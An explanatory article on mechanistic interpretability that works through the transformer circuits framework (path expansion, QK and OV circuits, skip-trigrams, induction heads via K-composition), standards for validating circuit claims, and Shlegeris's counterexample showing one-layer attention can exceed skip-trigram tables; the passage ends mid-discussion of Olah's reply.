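# Can mathematical frameworks for transformer circuits be validated in real language models?

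## What do these theories claim, and what would validate them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers. Nobody writes down how those weights turn text into a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the weights and the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

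Two bodies of theory shape much of the field. One is a set of equations for how transformers compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, developed these equations and applied them to models with at most two layers and without much of the usual architecture. GPT-3, a full-size model of the time, has 96 layers. The other is superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts share dimensions. Both theories grew out of toy models. How far they hold in real language models varies by claim, because some claims are theorems and others are guesses about what training produces.

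### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The models discussed here are decoder-only, which means that at each point in a text they predict what comes next using only what came before.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows "Data visualization empowers" split into four tokens, the last two of which are "em" and "powers". For simplicity, we treat each word of the Colosseum prompt as one token. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector has 768 entries in most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

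These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Write $h_0$ for the embedding. After $\ell$ layers the stream holds

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. No layer overwrites the stream. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

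The vector at "in" initially contains nothing about the Colosseum, and attention heads bring such information over. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "in" with the keys at "in" and each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "in". If "Colosseum" receives a weight of 0.9, most of that result comes from its value. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

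The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, typically to four times as many numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to the original size and adds it to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the MLP's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates these layers with factual recall. In the example, an MLP layer might add the information that the Colosseum is in Rome to the vector at "Colosseum".

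Before a layer uses the residual stream vector, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides the result by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned linear transformation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the full architecture of GPT-2 small, which has this step before every MLP.

The unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "in" into one score, or logit, for each token in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Rome" scores 2 higher than "Paris", the model gives it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability.

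The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. Interpretability researchers also use loss to gauge how much a part of a model matters, by removing the part and measuring the change in loss.

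Current models vary this design. Barez and colleagues list Llama 3, which has a different form of attention and a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3, whose MLP layers consist of many separate "experts". The account above describes the classical form, on which most of the theory is based.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this is a landmark". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the length of the activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature must change the behaviour associated with the concept.

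A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. A circuit for the Colosseum prompt might consist of an MLP layer that writes the city at the position of "Colosseum", an attention head that copies it to the position of "in", and the connection from there to the logit for "Rome". This is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires intervening on the model while it runs.

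The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Neither method shows what information the component supplied. If ablating an MLP layer stops the model from answering "Rome", the layer may have supplied the city, or only the information that the sentence is in English.

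Activation patching can help narrow down which components handle a particular piece of information. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's output with the saved version, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so a shift suggests that the component handles information about which landmark it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the difference between the two logits, partly because this also detects components that make the right answer less likely.

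The direction of the patch determines what it shows. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original run ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original into the altered run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose an answer requires both component A and component B. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising identifies both, but denoising either one alone does not restore it. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one has no effect because the other still produces it. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

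Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name. Patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the task requires it.

### Identities, approximations and hypotheses

Work on transformer circuits mixes claims of three kinds, and they need different support.

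Some are exact algebraic identities. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all the heads in a layer, $r^1, r^2, \ldots$, into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^i\, r^i.$$

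Each head adds separately to the residual stream. This follows from the rule for multiplying matrices in blocks, so it holds for every transformer with this design, whether it has one layer or 96, both before and after training. An experiment could reveal a bug in the code or a rounding error, but it could not produce a counterexample.

Other claims are approximations that ignore part of the model. The framework's equations leave out layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues show that most of it folds exactly into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the standard deviation does not, because the divisor changes with the input. Suppose a head's output would add 6 to the logit of "Rome" without the final division. With a divisor of 2, it adds 3. If another component writes a large vector that raises the divisor to 3, the same output adds 2. An equation with a fixed divisor misses this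 change, and only measurement on real text can show how much it matters.

Leaving out the MLP layers is a bigger step. Elhage and colleagues trained models without MLP layers, rather than treating the omission as an approximation to an ordinary model. Their findings are true of those models, but how far they apply to ordinary ones is a separate question.

Other claims are empirical hypotheses about what training produces. Elhage and colleagues report that their two-layer models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The algebra permits such heads but does not require them. A network with random weights obeys every identity in the framework, and there is no reason to expect it to contain an induction head. The superposition theory is also a hypothesis of this kind, and Barez and colleagues stress that it is still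 not established for large language models.

Experiments cannot refute an identity, because it is true whatever the weights are. It therefore cannot explain how a trained model differs from an untrained one, or how a model that knows where the Colosseum is differs from one that does not. It also doesn't show which terms of a sum matter. Ten equals both seven plus three and twelve minus two, but neither sum shows how someone arrived at ten. Written out in terms of tokens, the effect of a single head on the output is a table of about 2.5 billion numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare knowing such a table to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression, where it is clear how the output follows but nobody can hold all the weights in mind. The identities do give researchers a list of places to look, but what they will find there is an empirical question.

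One paper can easily move from an algebraic identity to an approximation to a hypothesis, and the certainty of the algebra does not extend to the later claims. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by a large group of the field's researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions.

### Four standards of validation

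The most common test of a circuit is whether it reproduces the behaviour. The researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with reference values and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". How well the circuit reproduces the behaviour is called its faithfulness. Barez and colleagues define a sufficiency score, the performance of the circuit alone divided by that of the full model, and a necessity score, the share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated. They estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

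Reproducing a model's behaviour is a weak standard, since a list of the model's answers to a thousand prompts would do so on those prompts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that more than one circuit can preserve a model's behaviour. They extracted circuits from transformers trained to predict steps in short formal proofs. Two versions of a model seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits. A more demanding test replaces parts of the model with parts built from the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of an image-recognition network in which researchers swapped the curve-detecting parts for simple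 handmade ones. This tests the researchers' account of what the parts do, whereas running a circuit alone tests only the choice of parts.

A second standard is to predict the effects of interventions before making them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Ablating a head that carries the city to "in" would hurt the answer, but so might ablating a head that only signals that a place name should follow. Patching from the Louvre prompt can distinguish the two, since patching the head that carries the city should turn "Rome" into "Paris", while patching the other should change little. Even then, the result depends on how the rest of the system reacts. In the paper's example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts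 singing at once, but the bird recovers from permanent damage to the same region.

An explanation should also predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold only for the sort of prompts used in the experiment, so success on more sentences about landmarks adds little evidence. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such text looks nothing like the training data, so knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition, as the hypothesis predicted. A similar test is to predict where a model will fail, which is harder to get right by luck.

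The most direct standard is to recover an independently known mechanism, called the ground truth. Researchers can write a simple algorithm into a transformer's weights by hand, or compile a program into them, then check whether an interpretability method finds it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a circuit-finding tool that passed a test of this kind. Such a result is evidence about the tool, and it applies to ordinary models only to the extent that trained networks resemble compiled ones. Nobody knows the ground truth for a language model trained on ordinary text, so claims about how such a model works have to rest on the other three standards or on some substitute for the ground truth.

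## How does the framework take apart an attention-only transformer?

Elhage and colleagues rewrite an attention-only transformer, usually described as a stack of layers, as a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output. They call this path expansion. Each term starts and ends at tokens, so a researcher can read it as a statement about words instead of unlabelled numbers. The rewriting is exact, except that it leaves out layer normalisation and biases.

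### Where a head looks and what it moves

The heads in a layer add separately to the residual stream, so the derivation can start with a single head. Let $x_j$ be the stream's vector at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ the head's value and output matrices. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part of it, so the head's output at position $i$ is

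$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The attention pattern $A$ mixes information across positions, and $W_{OV}$ acts on each position's vector. Elhage and colleagues write the combined operation as $A \otimes W_{OV}$. If two later positions attend equally to "Colosseum", they receive the same vector from it. Different attention weights would change only the vector's size.

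Queries and keys collapse in the same way:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Ordinary transformers also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) includes this division in its version of the formula. The framework omits it, which is harmless because $W_{QK}$ can absorb a constant.

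Only the two products affect the model's behaviour. Framework co-author Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. The individual numbers in a query, key or value therefore have no fixed meaning. In most of the framework's models, both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because each head has only 64 dimensions. A head therefore reads from a small part of the residual stream and writes to a small part.

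This algebra does not assign each head a separate function. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. Training required only the heads' combined contribution to be correct. Some heads specialised in one factor, some contributed jointly to a single factor, and others contributed to several.

### Models with no layers and one layer

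A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E.$$

This is a table with one logit for every pair of current and next tokens. Since the model predicts from the current token alone, it can at best match bigram statistics, which measure how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, but the model has to represent it with only a few hundred dimensions, so it can't store an arbitrary table. On the podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan asked Nanda whether multiplying the matrices out hides this restriction. Nanda did not know, but guessed that it was not a big problem, because most of what the restriction loses is noise.

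With one attention layer, the model becomes a product of three steps, and expanding the product gives a sum:

$$T = W_U\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big) W_E = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

Here $\text{Id}$ leaves its input unchanged. The first term is the direct path, the same table as in the zero-layer model. In a trained one-layer model, this table need not match the bigram statistics, because the heads supply part of them. Each remaining term is the path through one head.

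Let $t_j$ be the vector that has a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The logits at position $i$ are then

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j,$$

and the attention score behind $A^h_{ij}$ is $t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t_j$. Two tables therefore describe each head completely, apart from the effects of position. The QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives the score for every pair of attending and attended tokens. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the effect of every attended token on the logit of every possible next token. Nanda calls these the "full" circuits and uses the shorter names for $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

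Each component only adds to the residual stream, so multiplying one component's output weights by a later component's input weights shows how strongly the later one reads what the earlier one wrote, even when many layers lie between them. These products are called virtual weights.

### A head with three tokens

Take a vocabulary of "keep", "in" and "mind", in that order, a residual stream with two dimensions, and one head with a single dimension. Let the weights be

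$$W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_U = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 2.2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying them out gives the direct path, the OV circuit and the QK circuit:

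$$W_U W_E = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_U W_{OV} W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix},$$

$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2.2 & 0 & -2.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In the direct path and the OV circuit, each column represents an input token and each row a predicted token. In the QK circuit, each row represents an attending token and each column an attended token.

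Now run the model on "keep in". At "in", the scores are 2.2 for "keep" and 0 for "in" itself, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The logits for the next token are the sum of three paths:

| Path | "keep" | "in" | "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "in" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Through the head from "keep", 0.9 × (0, −2, 2) | 0 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Through the head from "in", 0.1 × (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
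| Total | 0 | −2.8 | 2.8 |

The ordinary layer-by-layer calculation gives the same result. The head adds (0, 1.8) to the (0, 1) already in the stream at "in", and the unembedding turns the sum, (0, 2.8), into the logits 0, −2.8 and 2.8. The head raises the probability of "mind" from about 67% to 94%.

The only nonlinear step before the logits is the softmax inside the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest running the model once to save the attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and every path contributes separately.

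Freezing attention isolates what a head moves but ignores how a change in the text would affect which tokens it attends to, so a frozen model no longer matches the original once the text changes. In the example, if we replace "keep" with "mind" but hold the attention weight at 0.9, the head contributes (0, 1.8, −1.8) and the model predicts "in". If the head recomputes its attention, the weight on the first token falls to 0.1, the contribution shrinks to (0, 0.2, −0.2), and the model still predicts "mind".

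The example also leaves out position, which can matter a great deal. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits a one-layer model into the same three parts, then divides the QK and OV circuits into terms for tokens and terms for positions. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes a one-head model trained to output the largest number in a short list. Its QK circuit showed no clear pattern until the author added the position vectors, which revealed that larger numbers always received more attention. The OV circuit had a bright diagonal, which means that each number raised its own logit most. The model therefore finds the maximum by attending most to the largest number and raising that number's logit.

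With the widely used rotary embeddings, the distance between two tokens affects the attention pattern but not each head's OV matrix. *RoVE* (2026) starts from the framework's one-layer expansion to describe a form of attention in which distance also affects the value pathway.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

In a one-layer model, an attention head links an attended token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram because other tokens may lie between the first two. They searched the QK and OV circuits of trained models for large entries and found, for instance, that "Israel" earlier in a text followed by "K" makes the model more likely to predict "nes" next, as in "Knesset".

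Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the logit of a token that has already appeared. Some of this copying depends on how the tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

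Reading skip-trigrams from the tables is an approximation, since softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other tokens in the text. The tables nevertheless explain a class of errors. Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of three tokens that has to split into two factors:

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c).$$

The attended token is $a$, the current token is $b$ and the predicted token is $c$. The QK circuit supplies the factor $f_1$ and the OV circuit supplies the factor $f_2$. Neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$.

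Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.9 from "in" and 0.8 from "at", and its OV circuit adds 2, before weighting, to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore adds 1.8 to both logits after "in" and 1.6 to both after "at". It cannot support the two correct phrases without also supporting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The direct path can lower "bay" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier. Nanda notes that a model can avoid this problem by using a different head for each phrase.

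Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights. They did not measure how much the errors increase the model's loss or test whether they persist in larger models.

### Measuring copying

The tables are too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify copying and chose one based on eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. When $M$ is an OV circuit and $\lambda$ is positive, $v$ represents a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. These tokens might be plural words or different spellings of one word.

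*explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* gives the statistic as

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score equals 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 when they are all negative. For a random matrix it should be near 0, since positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely. The three-token head above scores −1 because its only nonzero eigenvalue is −2. This fits the fact that attending to "mind" lowers the logit of "mind". The calculation takes little compute for real models because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a researcher can reorder the product and work with a 64 by 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 by 50,000 one.

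By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree. Direct inspection of the weights agreed.

A high score does not prove that a head copies every token, though. Consider the OV circuit

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect copying score, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so the statistic can show copying on average even when attending to some tokens lowers their own logits. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and also considered examining the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but they didn't regard any of them as a robust definition. Some heads in slightly larger models copy gender, number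 and tense from nearby words, which no token-by-token definition captures well.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. When a head makes real use of what an earlier head wrote, the two heads compose. The earlier output can enter through any of the later head's three inputs. Nanda illustrates them with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

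- Q-composition changes the query. An earlier component notices "located" and adds to the stream at "in" the information that a place should follow, so the later head looks for a place.
- K-composition changes the key. The stream at "Tower" contains the information that this token ends a proper noun, which helps the later head find it.
- V-composition changes the value. The stream at "Tower" contains the information that the landmark is in Paris, and the later head moves that to "in".

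Path expansion separates these effects. For the logits, the product now has a factor for each layer:

$$T = W_U\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big) W_E.$$

Expanding it gives the direct path, a term for each head in either layer, and a term for each pair consisting of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. The pair terms come from V-composition and have the form

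$$\big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big).$$

Each pair of heads has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

Q- and K-composition appear in the expansion of the attention scores instead. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $r_i$ the total output of the first layer there. A second-layer head's score is

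$$(e_i + r_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + r_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + r_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK} r_j.$$

The term $r_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$ is Q-composition, $e_i^\top W_{QK} r_j$ is K-composition, and $r_i^\top W_{QK} r_j$ uses both.

The number of terms grows very quickly as layers are added. Two layers of 12 heads give $13^2 = 169$ terms in the logits alone. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the shape of GPT-2 small, would have $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. Nanda told AXRP that interpreting every path in such an expansion is not reasonable, and that the aim is to find the paths that matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) keeps the count smaller by using the expansion to define connections between blocks instead of complete paths. Its two-layer model, which includes MLP layers, has 15 such connections,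 or 23 when the attention layers are expanded.

To find the heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues measured the virtual weights between them. For K-composition they computed

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The ratio is large when the later head reads from the part of the stream to which the earlier head writes. In the two-layer model they studied, K-composition with one first-layer head stood out, though a later correction to their diagram revealed further composition. That first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token.

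### How K-composition makes an induction head

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. To continue the repetition, an induction head at the second "Harry" has to attend to "Potter". In a one-layer model the score for that pair can depend only on the two tokens and their positions. Nothing at "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. With two layers, a previous-token head can supply this information:

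1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at "Potter" attends to "Harry" and writes to the stream at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" forms a query from the token "Harry".
3. That query matches the key at "Potter", because the induction head computes the key from what the previous-token head wrote.
4. The induction head takes its value from the token "Potter" itself, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Potter".

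Only the key uses the output of an earlier head, so this is K-composition. If the previous-token head $p$ puts all its attention on the preceding token, the relevant part of the score is

$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{p}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}.$$

The score at position $j$ thus depends on the token at $j-1$. If the matrix in brackets gives a high score when two tokens are identical, the head attends to the position right after each earlier occurrence of the current token. The same weights work for any repeated token, including a name that never appeared in training. One-layer copying instead relies on learned statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow which.

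*Induction heads illustrated* explains how Q-composition can produce the same behaviour. A first-layer head at the second "Harry" finds the first one and copies its position. The second-layer head then uses this position in its query to attend one position after it. This mechanism requires position information that a head can move through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues added position vectors only to the inputs of the queries and keys, which blocks the mechanism unless the model reconstructs the positions itself. An induction head's attention pattern therefore does not show which mechanism produced it.

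### Testing the account

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads' function on repeated random tokens. They scaled each attention weight by the length of the value vector it multiplies, because an induction head that finds no match attends to a special token at the start of the text, from which it moves very little information. The heads passed, which is good evidence of where they attend on repeated text, but a head that worked through Q-composition could pass the same test.

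The eigenvalue check examines the mechanism. The proposed algorithm requires the K-composition matrix to match identical tokens and the OV circuit to copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had selected these heads for their large K-composition. But a large matrix can just as well have negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not use the OV circuits. The result still has the same weaknesses as the copying statistic.

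They also needed to check the virtual attention heads. Each one seemed unimportant, but 144 small terms could still add up to something. These terms exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to set to zero. Elhage and colleagues got round this with a series of runs, which they call term importance analysis. For a two-layer model it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
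2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output but add zero to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the embeddings, and the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it with the same patterns, again saving each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. The logits now include the direct path and all paths through one head.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include the effect of first-layer heads on the values in the second layer, so the logits now include the virtual attention heads as well.

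The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the newly added paths contribute, given the paths already present. Virtual attention heads made only a small difference. Among the paths that pass through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered most.

This is evidence against V-composition in that model, but not for or against Q- or K-composition, because the frozen attention patterns already include their effects. An induction head counts here as a path through one head, even though it needs the previous-token head to attend to the right position. Testing that dependence would require a different experiment, in which the previous-token head is deleted and the attention recomputed.

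### What the authors claimed for larger models

Elhage and colleagues claimed that their methods could explain portions of large language models, because attention heads in a full transformer still read from and write to the residual stream, and some circuits seem to consist mainly of attention heads. They reported seeing induction heads in large models too, again built on K-composition with a previous-token head, but left the evidence to a later paper. They also speculated that virtual attention heads would matter more in larger models, because their number grows much faster than the number of ordinary heads. A virtual head could also handle a job too small to justify a whole head, such as tracking whether a text is in the past tense.

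"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" estimates that attention alone can explain less than a third of a large model, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters. The paper reports little success in interpreting MLP neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. It does not present its algebra as new, since earlier work on the expressive power of transformers had already derived the same expansion of the logits into paths. The paper's contribution was to use that expansion to reverse engineer trained models.

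## Does the framework fully explain the small models it was built on?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that no "algorithmic mystery" remains in a one-layer attention-only transformer once its weights are expressed as tables of bigrams and skip-trigrams. Later work challenged this claim and the simple account of induction heads in two-layer models. The equations remained valid, but the short explanations researchers drew from them were incomplete.

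### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a one-layer transformer can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. For example, a language might have only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth character from the first three. The current token is always Q, so bigrams don't help. No single earlier token helps either, because T and F are equally likely after each of A, B, C and D.

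A skip-trigram model adds a fixed contribution for each earlier token. Let $u_A$ be the amount by which an earlier A raises the logit of T relative to that of F when the current token is Q. Define $u_B$, $u_C$ and $u_D$ in the same way, and let $b$ be the contribution of Q itself. To get all four strings right, the model needs

$$u_A + u_C + b > 0, \qquad u_B + u_D + b > 0,$$
$$u_A + u_D + b < 0, \qquad u_B + u_C + b < 0.$$

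Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives $u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + 2b > 0$. Adding the two in the second line gives $u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + 2b < 0$, so no set of numbers can satisfy all four inequalities.

A one-layer transformer with two heads solves the task easily. Shlegeris gave the heads these attention scores from Q, along with the token whose logit each head raises:

| Attended token | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
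|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

"ACQ" contains no B, so head 1 puts almost all its attention on C and raises T. Head 2 attends to A and adds nothing. On "ADQ", head 1 attends to D and raises F. If the string starts with B, head 1 attends to the B and adds nothing, while head 2 raises F for "BCQ" and T for "BDQ".

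This works because of the softmax. Head 1's attention to C is

$$\frac{e^{s_C}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the token at position $j$ and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The numerator is the same in "ACQ" and "BCQ", but in "BCQ" the B makes the denominator enormous, and the weight on C falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The effect of C therefore depends on whether B is present. The scores don't need to be so extreme: with 10 in place of 100,000, the weight on C in "BCQ" would still be below 0.005%.

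Patterns one token longer would solve this particular task. But Shlegeris argued that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that patterns of that length cannot.

The framework's algebra still holds in the counterexample, since the QK and OV circuits, combined with the softmax, predict the output exactly. The mistake is to interpret their entries one at a time. Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that attention depends on all earlier tokens, yet they also described every parameter as "contextualized and understandable". In the example, only the entries for C and D explain why head 1 has a high score for B.

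Shlegeris gave a hypothetical example of how this could mislead someone studying a real model. A head might link related nouns in news articles but have no effect in Python code, because there it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone looking only at the head's largest skip-trigrams would not notice this. There is little evidence about how much such effects matter in trained models. Participants in a Redwood research programme looked into it and found, in Shlegeris's summary, that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe the model "somewhat but not excellently".

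### All possible inputs or only likely ones

Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, replied that the example shows skip-trigrams competing for attention. He knew that they competed but had not realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He compared it to proteins, which differ in their tendency to bind to other proteins, called binding affinity. A protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity. The affinities still describe the proteins correctly, but predicting what binds to what also requires knowing which proteins are present.

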